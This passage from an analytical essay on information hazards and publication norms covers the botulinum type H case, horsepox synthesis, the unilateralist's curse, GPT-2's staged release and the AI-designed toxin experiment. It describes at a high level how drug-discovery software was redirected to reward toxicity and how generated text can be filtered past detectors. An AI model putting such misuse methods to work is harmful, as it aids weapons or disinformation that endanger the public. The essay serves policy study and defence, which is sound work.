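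Rummel's suspicion was right. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that, within a year of receiving the strain, CDC scientists found that the toxin combined parts of types A and F and that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team had used an older, weaker antitoxin. The California department defended its caution, saying that it did not usually deal with discoveries that affected national security and that it had seen no immediate threat requiring haste.

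Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes the most alarming claim about type H, which was false. Withholding the strain and the sequence kept them from the people best able to discover the error. If the CDC had received the strain when it first asked, it might have found the error before the papers appeared. The delay would have been worse if the alarm had been justified, because work on a new antitoxin would have started more than two years late.

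The case supports sharing Arnon's sequence with people who could check the finding more than it supports posting it online. An anonymous reviewer for the journal warned that the papers would be of little use without the sequence, but agreed that immediate release was too risky and suggested publishing it after a year or two. Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, praised the California team for noticing the danger and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. In a commentary in the same journal, which CIDRAP summarised, he said the team could have shared the sequence confidentially with qualified laboratories. To stop researchers from using secrecy against competitors, he suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that the restriction expire on a set date. His proposal was a form of tiered access, which a journal later adopted for a paper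 on AI-designed toxins.

### More than a choice between openness and secrecy

Lewis and colleagues argue that how dangerous a fact is depends partly on who might use it, so it is a mistake to place every decision about disclosure on one scale from openness to secrecy. A hostile state may have the laboratories and skilled staff to exploit a finding that would be useless to a lone terrorist. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, hiding an easy discovery does little good, because they probably know it already, and secrecy mainly hurts the defenders. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, even an easy discovery may be worth withholding, because most of them would never make it themselves.

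Openness and secrecy can also backfire. American officials' public worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme, which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Late attempts at secrecy are especially risky, because a public quarrel over a paper reveals to attackers which approaches experts fear and may bring notoriety to scientists who want it.

Lewis and colleagues offer three principles. Before starting a project, scientists should try to predict whether it will produce hazardous information. They should describe how, and how much, the information would help well-meaning people and dangerous ones. They should then release it in whatever way puts dangerous people at the greatest disadvantage. That might mean checking who receives the details, or not pointing out how someone could misuse a result.

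They suggest judging how much a finding would help an attacker by treating it as a piece of a puzzle. If a weapon requires five separate discoveries, publishing one brings an attacker only a little closer when the other four are unknown, but supplies the last piece when the others are already in textbooks. The most dangerous piece is the one that is hardest to find. It may be a broadly useful new technique, or the practical skill that scientists acquire at the bench and seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. The danger can also grow after publication if a necessary technology becomes cheaper.

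Lewis and colleagues use this reasoning to distinguish cases that a single scale would treat alike. They lean towards at least limited disclosure of the toxin's sequence, because the worst plausible result was a new terror weapon. Even states have struggled to spread toxins widely enough for mass killing. They think publishing the mousepox work needed a stronger justification, because it gave attackers more of the information they would need and the worst result was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilisation. With bird flu, they suggest counting nature among the "bad actors". Publishing the mutations helps people who want to misuse them, but hiding them makes it harder to notice the same changes in wild birds.

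The puzzle test is useful, but it assumes that someone can see most of the puzzle, including what attackers already know. The NSABB's members could not agree on that even with the finished papers in front of them. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when the danger is unclear, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But they also say information that clarifies the danger is very valuable, and in the toxin case caution delayed that information.

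### Horsepox and review before the experiment

In 2017 news broke that a team had assembled horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments it had bought commercially. The team published its paper in 2018 and presented the virus as a possible vaccine. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the MIT biologist Esvelt (2018) accepts that the virus was physically harmless but calls the publication an information hazard. Specialists already knew that such a virus could be assembled, because other scientists had assembled much larger genomes, but most other people learned it only when news reports explained that the same approach might produce a far deadlier virus.

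Esvelt's main complaint is that experts discussed safety only after the work was done. If they had known of the plan, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits. The team might have tested the vaccine and published the results without saying where the virus came from, or shown that the technique worked by assembling a virus of similar size that has no deadly relative. Scientists rarely ask for such advice because they fear a competitor will hear of their plans and publish first.

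He proposes that independent experts from several fields confidentially review any plan to build a virus that can copy itself and infect mammalian cells. He prefers fully public plans for gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, because they work slowly, are easy to detect, and affect shared ecosystems. He and his colleagues consulted outside experts before publishing their gene-drive method.

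Esvelt also asks scientists to stop citing hazardous papers, because citations that may seem harmless individually can together lead any reader to the most dangerous details. He follows his own advice by deliberately omitting references from a paragraph about viral genomes that anyone can find online. But readers cannot check a claim without its evidence, and the type H case showed that an alarming claim can survive when others cannot test it. Omitting citations is easier to defend when specialists can already confirm the claim, as they can with the existence of those genomes.

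Esvelt also proposes reducing the danger without restricting papers, by having companies that sell synthetic DNA check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. In 2018 such screening was voluntary, and suppliers accounting for about 20% of the market did not do it. The list would itself be hazardous, so he suggests encrypting it and letting each expert add sequences that the others cannot see.

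US policy had already moved towards earlier decisions. In February 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. One was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Without it, scientists might create a pandemic threat that would otherwise never exist. Another condition was that researchers expected to share the results widely, so officials had to consider secrecy before funding the work rather than after a paper reached a journal.

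In 2014, government laboratories mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. These accidents involved materials rather than publications, but they led the government to stop funding some work on flu and related threats until it had adopted new rules. Like its earlier policies, the government's May 2024 policy applied only to research it funded. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the No Blue Sky principle.

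Early review avoids the need to suppress a finished result, but reviewers must predict what the research will find. They could easily have flagged the bird flu experiments, which were meant to increase transmissibility, but they would be more likely to miss an unexpected result like the one in the mousepox study.

### The unilateralist's curse

Reviewing one laboratory's plans does not help much if several other laboratories can make the same discovery and publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that publication is then too likely, even if everyone involved is careful and well-meaning.

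Suppose that ten laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory weighs the question alone and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that a given laboratory judges correctly is 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%. In general, if *p* is each laboratory's chance of making this mistake and *N* is the number of laboratories, the chance of publication is

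$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is about 41% with five laboratories and about 88% with twenty. The most optimistic laboratory determines whether the work is published, and the more laboratories there are, the more likely it is that one of them is far too optimistic. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

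The model treats the laboratories' mistakes as independent, but scientists who read the same journals and share the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten laboratories always agreed, the chance of publication would fall back to 10%. Real cases lie somewhere between, so the 65% figure is an illustration of the problem rather than an estimate of how often it occurs.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859. He reportedly thought that a few could do little harm, but the rabbits devastated farmland.

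They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning, but with an information hazard, sharing may spread the hazardous information. Without talking, each laboratory can instead assume that its own estimate is the most optimistic and require a larger estimated benefit before publishing. In one version of the model, where a typical error is 1, a lone laboratory should publish if it estimates the net benefit to be above zero. With two laboratories, each should require an estimate of 0.54, and with four, an estimate of 1.

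The laboratories can also defer to the group. Each keeps its own opinion but follows a law, a vote or its best guess at how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They cite a group of journals that agreed, after two worrying studies in the early 2000s, to screen papers for possible misuse and seek outside advice. If the ten laboratories in the example voted, the chance that at least six would make the same mistake and form a majority for publication is about 1 in 7,000.

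One objection is that deference favours inaction, when much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most others with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They concede that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past, when scholars deferred too much to authority, but doubt that modern scientists, who win prizes for being first, need the same encouragement to act alone.

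The objection is stronger against a veto than against a vote. Suppose instead that publication would be beneficial and each of the ten laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If any one of them can block the paper, the chance that at least one does is again about 65%. If a majority decides, the chance that the paper fails to win a majority is less than 0.2%. Bostrom and colleagues count such blocking as the same curse in reverse. Deference can also lead to more disclosure. In the toxin case, federal officials wanted the strain, and deferring to them would have released it years earlier.

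If the voters share a bias, however, deferring to their vote spreads it. Most of the experts at the Geneva meeting favoured full publication, including the two scientists whose papers were in question. Peter Sandman, a consultant on communicating risk, told CIDRAP that how much safety is enough is a question of values for society, not for experts "who have a horse in the race". Bostrom and colleagues raise the same problem but don't resolve it. They suggest that the voters might include everyone a decision affects, but a public vote on a dangerous paper would require telling the public about the paper.

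### Frameworks and complaints since 2018

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure meant to make these principles routine in biosecurity research at RAND, an American policy institute. Before a project begins, its leader answers up to ten questions about the hazards and benefits it might produce, which usually takes less than half an hour. Approved projects then require a longer form of 16 questions, due within eight weeks of the start and no later than the project's midpoint. The team repeats both forms before publishing.

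Some of the answers give scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, and a grid combines the two scores into a level of risk. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 is intermediate risk, and the team may publish it without the methods or sensitive data. At the next level, the team shares results only with selected people who need them. At the highest level, it does not do the research.

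The scores are less exact than they look. Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. If the possible harm were a million deaths, the first would mean 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. They recommend special care with unlikely catastrophes, which matter most in this field. RAND's leaders can consult an independent panel but make the final decision themselves, so RAND still judges its own work.

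Some people in the field think that caution has gone too far. Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have complained that fear of information hazards has weakened reasoning about biosecurity. Senior people disagree about what is safe to discuss, and they cannot always explain their objections without spreading the dangerous information. Newcomers therefore adopt senior people's conclusions without learning the reasons, and concentrate on a few approved projects such as stockpiling protective equipment. Outsiders also become suspicious when advocates cannot give their full reasons for a policy.

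These complaints are personal accounts and do not show how common the problem is. One grantmaker replied that much of the silence has other causes, such as lack of time to write things up and worries about donors and publicity. The critics suggested a manual on what not to share, a hotline for doubtful cases and a private forum. The manual would be hard to write because clear examples of what not to share could themselves be hazardous.

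## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

Computer scientists faced the question of withholding results later than biologists did. In 2018 Brent Hecht of Northwestern University said in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* that their core principle was that "openness is a fundamental good". He had begun to doubt that principle but still wanted researchers to publish potentially harmful work, along with a discussion of what might reduce the harm. Jack Clark of the AI company OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought researchers should occasionally withhold such work. Scharre's example was a harmful finding that is difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. A few months later OpenAI tried withholding its own program, GPT-2.

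### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages. The full version has about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good passage. On topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. The model also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

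GPT-2 is primitive by the standards of 2026, when the leading models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is also cheap to reproduce. According to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced in January 2026 that he could train an equally capable model in three hours for about $73. Training the original had cost OpenAI about $43,000.

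In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

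OpenAI's February announcement promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI moved to a "staged release" in May, so the plan took shape after critics had objected to the first decision. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), however, presents the whole nine months as a deliberate staged release, in which OpenAI used its findings about smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones.

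### What OpenAI learned between releases

OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger models under negotiated agreements. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. OpenAI reported in November that the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The small last increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. It shows that the final step added little risk, but not that the earlier steps were safe. OpenAI also reported a Cornell test using GPT-2 articles that a person had selected. In that test, 72% of one group judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Many readers who noticed mistakes in the generated stories explained them away.

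Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each cause.

OpenAI also built a detector that identified the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but thought a website would need accuracy closer to 99.9% or better. To see why, suppose that one in every hundred posts on a site is machine-written, and that the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be the work of people.

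OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found some people discussing how they might misuse GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, which would make it a minor case of Bostrom's attention hazard. Hagendorff doubted that the monitoring was reliable, since it could reveal public plans but not private ones or the work of skilled, well-funded groups. Solaiman and colleagues concede that they could not rule out misuse by states.

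### Two students decide whether to publish

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his version on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He explained in *Addendum* that his model, though imperfect, might help somebody build a better one with less computing time, and that releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

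Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice that August. They had never worked on language models, and they estimated that training theirs cost $50,000 in computing, which Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy. Since so many people could copy it, they thought a public version would do more to help those building defences. They tried several times to ask OpenAI about technical details but got no useful answer. OpenAI complained that it could seldom find out how other groups' replications were going.

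This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Leahy chose to keep his model private, but one group's decision to publish was enough to put a full-sized version online. Gokaslan and Cohen's model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests, so for roughly the last two months of the staged release, anyone could download a close substitute for the model OpenAI was withholding.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release, which makes it hard to credit the delay with preventing any. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 was not yet useful enough to abuse. Solaiman and colleagues say it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from it without a person checking them. The delay did give researchers time to study detection and bias before the largest model came out.

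A post on the blog dynomight argues that keeping an AI system's details secret does little for safety because the demonstration is the most dangerous part. In Bostrom's terms, this would make the idea hazard greater than the data hazard. The case of GPT-2 partly supports this argument. After OpenAI showed what the model could do and described how it worked, two students reproduced it within six months without its code or data. But they needed a large donation of computing, so withholding the trained model still hindered spammers without similar resources.

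### Publicity and scrutiny

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular machine-learning library, called the February announcement fearmongering and a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before other researchers could examine it. One headline that followed was "Brace for the robot apocalypse." In EFF's view, OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without detailed analysis, and had prevented independent researchers from checking how serious those risks were. EFF also feared that private laboratories, which already had commercial reasons for secrecy, would take OpenAI's example as permission to publish less.

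*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the decision. It argued that fake media had never been easier to produce, that people had never relied more on social media for the truth, and that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how others might misuse their models.

The charge that OpenAI sought publicity is hard to settle because it concerns motives. Hagendorff accepts that researchers can use a decision to withhold results as marketing, especially if they show the results to selected journalists. A company could want attention and also be sincerely worried.

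EFF's complaint about scrutiny doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. It resembles the botulinum toxin case, where the people best placed to correct an alarming claim could not examine the evidence. OpenAI partly addressed this by sharing the model with four partners, but each agreement required long negotiation, and most researchers in the field still had to wait for access.

### Why a text generator is not like a software flaw

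OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, to give the maker time to write a fix, or patch, before publishing the details. Many specialists call this practice coordinated disclosure.

EFF called the comparison useless for GPT-2. It argued that society was vulnerable, so no maker could patch the problem, and that OpenAI had set no date for a final release. EFF thought waiting would only increase the danger, because powerful institutions would reproduce the work while the public remained uninformed.

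Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that OpenAI's critics relied on comparisons with computer security too. Gokaslan objected that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI waited several. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he acknowledged the dangers but said they were a reason for openness, because defenders needed to study the tools. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides were borrowing conclusions from a field where openness works unusually well.

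They propose a framework for comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of research, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worthwhile.

For attackers, two factors matter:

- *Whether they would get the knowledge anyway.* They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers sometimes add that another team will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this excuse. They ask researchers to consider what decision they would want the whole field to make.
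- *Whether they can use it.* This depends on whether they read and understand research, and on how much else they need besides the publication. They may also be able to turn defensive knowledge to attack, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall within it depends on what researchers release. A new insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one.

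For defenders, the framework has five factors:

- *Whether they would know anyway.* A warning is valuable when there are many hidden weaknesses, and redundant when there is one obvious way to do harm.
- *Whether they can use the knowledge.*
- *How many more people will work on a solution* because of the publication.
- *Whether an effective solution exists.* A superficial weakness is easier to repair than one built into the whole system, and some attacks overwhelm any defence.
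- *How hard it is to spread the solution.* A company can change its website for everyone at once. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

If a web browser has a flaw that lets a malicious page steal passwords, attackers have a fair chance of finding it themselves, because software flaws are plentiful and usually easier to find than scientific discoveries. The browser's maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many browsers install it automatically. If the discoverer waits for the patch before publishing, attackers gain little and other programmers learn what to look for in their own code. All the main factors favour disclosure after a short delay.

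A government might have been able to build its own version of GPT-2, but a small propaganda group probably could not, so a public release would have helped that group. There was also no patch for the weakness it could be used to exploit, people's tendency to trust fluent writing. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example of criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is too useful to give up. Warning people to distrust what they read may also make them stop believing true reports.

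Automatic detection is a weaker defence than a software patch, because forgers can run their text through a detector and keep only what passes. The team behind Grover, a fake-news generator built for research, found that text that passed such a filter was harder to detect. The largest defenders, such as Facebook, also employed many AI researchers who might have discovered the same things without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will help misuse more than it helps prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this will happen more often in AI than in computer security.

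EFF and Shevlane and Dafoe agree that nobody can patch society the way developers patch software. EFF concludes that people must learn about the danger sooner, while Shevlane and Dafoe think that learning about it will not protect them very well. Evidence collected by Solaiman and colleagues gives each side some support. In one study, a tool that highlighted suspicious words raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. Even with the tool, readers were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

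Grover's makers argued more specifically that defenders needed access to the generator, because they had found that it was the best detector of its own fake text. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. It got higher accuracy by adapting a model not designed to generate text than by adapting a version of GPT-2 of similar capacity. Such a detector can learn from samples of GPT-2's writing without access to the model itself. OpenAI had published a large set of these samples in May, including some from the versions it was withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend this kind of selective release because it favours defenders. However, it has limits, as the accuracy of one simple detector fell to 76% when OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews.

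The framework leads to a different conclusion for AI that searches software for flaws, which Hagendorff lists among the sensitive uses of machine learning. These flaws can again be fixed with a patch. If attackers have similar tools, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so there is more reason to tell software makers quickly and less reason to keep the flaws secret for long. The main danger is that AI could find flaws faster than people can repair them. In that case, publishing each flaw after a fixed delay would expose users whose software still had no patch. Releasing the search tool itself is riskier than reporting what it finds, because an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion therefore applies better to AI that exploits human habits than to AI that exploits code.

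### What computer scientists thought about publication norms

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divide openness into what researchers release, when they release it and to whom. OpenAI varied all three with GPT-2, releasing smaller models first, waiting months between releases, and giving the full model to selected partners before the public. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers publish everything needed to run their systems anyway, often for practical or commercial reasons.

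They trace much of the disagreement to different beliefs about the facts. People disagree about whether misuse is a greater risk than concentrating power in a few wealthy laboratories, whether restricting one release achieves anything if another group can copy it, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. If such systems are coming soon, it makes sense to practise on a fairly harmless one. OpenAI gave this justification in February 2019, when it wrote that the field would eventually have to deal with publication norms. The lack of misuse does not refute this argument, because it never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous, but the same argument could justify delaying almost any model.

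Hagendorff wanted machine-learning researchers to assess risks before publication, as some biologists do. He rejected the excuse that somebody else will make the discovery anyway, arguing that others might not and that researchers who hold back can set an example. The GPT-2 case provides evidence for and against his view. Grover's developers at first withheld their larger models, and the company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own, but the Brown students published their model precisely because OpenAI had not published its own.

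He also expects career incentives and preprints to get in the way, as they do in biology. He reports that mathematicians asked whether they would publish a method for breaking common encryption typically reply that they would post it at once, because it is their right. But he does not think secrecy is always right. Citing Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness in AI development, he warns that intelligence agencies may hold dangerous capabilities that the public ought to know about.

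Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full model. They emailed 3,030 people who had papers accepted at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. One question asked whether companies, governments and universities that do machine-learning research should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. Of those who answered, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed.

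The 59% figure measures support for discussing the risks, which is much less demanding than support for withholding results. While 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model, so few thought that OpenAI had broken an absolute rule by withholding GPT-2. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat less influential publication records, so the figures may not represent the whole field.

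In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required authors to describe the wider effects of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supported such requirements but warned that stricter rules might create a "black market" for research. Papers too risky for journals could circulate elsewhere, where they would escape criticism and might become more dangerous.

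The institute thought this unlikely to happen on a large scale, because most people able to do advanced AI research are employed by universities or companies, and their careers depend on publishing in respected places. It also argued that a journal's approval can itself do harm by bringing a risky paper wider attention and making readers less critical. The GPT-2 case suggests that open defiance may be more common than secret exchange, since Gokaslan and Cohen published under their own names and explained their reasons.

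### Staged release after GPT-2

Staging works only while the developer keeps control of the model. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the trained model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the model 12 days later. The paper also says that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so a leak can end the delay before the research has begun.

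A developer can keep control of a model by running it on its own computers and letting users send it requests. Hagendorff recommended this in 2019 because the developer can then limit how often people use the model and forbid harmful purposes. This arrangement also leaves a great deal of power with the developer. Whittlestone and Ovadya had already warned that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

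Clark, who had helped plan GPT-2's release, returned to the decision in an essay five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. The comparison fits GPT-2, because machine-written text did become cheap and convincing, but only with later models.

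In late 2026 the leading AI companies have stronger models than those they have released. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is holding a model back for safety or for commercial reasons, and its own testers may hesitate to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors could then report unflattering results without fearing that the company would cut off their access.

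## Papers on AI-designed toxins, 2022 and 2025

OpenAI could withhold GPT-2 because it had built and trained the model itself. Two teams later showed how AI might help design toxins, but anyone could download the software they used or something similar, so they could withhold only the details of what they had done with it.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI made for drug discovery. The small North Carolina company looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try misusing their own software.

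The software proposes new molecules and scores them using predictions from other models. Normally it rewards molecules that are predicted to act on the intended target in the body and penalizes those that are likely to be poisonous. Urbina and Ekins rewarded predicted toxicity instead, and steered the software towards molecules resembling a known nerve agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. Some were existing chemical weapons, although the training data had not included them. Many were new, and the models predicted that they would be more toxic than the nerve agent.

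These results were all predictions. The team did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether a chemist could make them. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and they decided not to narrow the list any further.

In 2022, they and two co-authors described the exercise in a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It explained the general idea but left out details of the method, which only the journal's reviewers saw. Ekins's slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, add that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before the team submitted it. The team had already censored the text, but the editor and reviewers cut more. After five months, the journal accidentally released the commentary before telling the team.

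### Whether the warning was worth the attention

Ekins's slides list what followed: a White House briefing, a call from the FBI, and coverage in outlets from *The Economist* to *National Geographic*. At a 2025 workshop, he said that people who wanted to use the technology for harm, including to design chemical weapons, had also contacted him, and that he had refused to help (National Academies, *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity*, 2025). He had no training in dual-use research and had not weighed the risks against the benefits. He said that because he owned the company, "I am the oversight". He would probably not have published if he had foreseen the consequences.

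Those enquiries are direct evidence of an attention hazard, which is usually hard to observe. The evidence is weak, however, because the workshop record does not give the number of people who enquired or indicate whether any of them could have made a weapon.

Some specialists thought the commentary had raised a false alarm. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that a program built to avoid toxicity can also be used to find toxic molecules. He considered the practical threat very low because the models cannot reliably predict whether a molecule can be made cheaply in quantity, a weapon has to meet many requirements besides toxicity, and existing weapons are lethal enough for anyone willing to use them. He feared that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hindered honest research without stopping a determined state.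 Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* quotes some of the coverage he had in mind, including a suggestion that such weapons projects might already be under way.

A drug designer raised a more technical doubt in an online discussion of the commentary *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*. The designer argued that programs like this one are good at finding molecules similar to known drugs but much worse at finding better ones, because their predictions become unreliable as they move away from the examples they learned from. If so, the predictions of molecules deadlier than any known weapon are the least reliable. If one in a thousand of the 40,000 candidates really was that toxic, the list would contain 40 such molecules, but the program's predictions could not be used to identify them among the other 39,960.

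Another reader asked the drug designer to delete the comment as a potential "info-hazard", because it also mentioned where such models could help an attacker. The concern was reasonable, but deleting the comment would have removed an informed argument that the danger was overstated. The botulinum toxin case had already shown how secrecy can keep people from challenging an exaggerated alarm.

Scientific American asked outside experts whether the team had gone too far or not far enough. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, approved of the decision to stop because he thought the researchers had a duty not to go further once they could show a potential threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said past weapons programmes had often failed to do in practice what looked possible in theory. She thought regulation might be premature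 without evidence that the technology made weapons easier to develop.

To answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the team would have had to make and test the molecules, which Wolpe thought it was right not to do. A responsible demonstration of this kind will always leave doubt about the real danger. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, therefore limits the team's finding to how easily a drug-design program can be redirected towards harm. That finding doesn't depend on whether any particular molecule is toxic.

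If von Csefalvay is right that the trick was obvious, the commentary gave skilled attackers almost no help. It could still help defenders, because people can know that a technique would work without having considered who might use it. Ekins and Urbina worked in the field every day and wrote that the thought of misuse had never struck them. The commentary was probably more useful to drug designers and officials than to poisoners, though it did lead some dangerous people to contact Ekins.

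The 2022 paper offered no quick remedy, which weakened it as a warning. The team suggested waiting lists and hosted access for such software, as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, along with ethics training and a hotline for reporting misuse. It also noted that hundreds of companies make chemicals to order, with few checks on new toxic chemicals. Companies that make DNA to order do have a system of checks, which the second team set out to test.

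### How companies screen DNA orders

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. A scientist who has designed a protein on a computer usually has a specialist company make DNA that encodes it, then puts the DNA into cells, which make the protein.

As Esvelt recommended, a careful company compares each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. It also checks who the customer is. Governments publish lists of dangerous agents, but these are not organised by sequence, so companies had to compile a shared database through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in ten countries. The system is still fairly weak. The National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results,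 Models, and Tools* (2025) describes it as based on voluntary guidance, and *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the American think tank IFP, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on the problem full-time.

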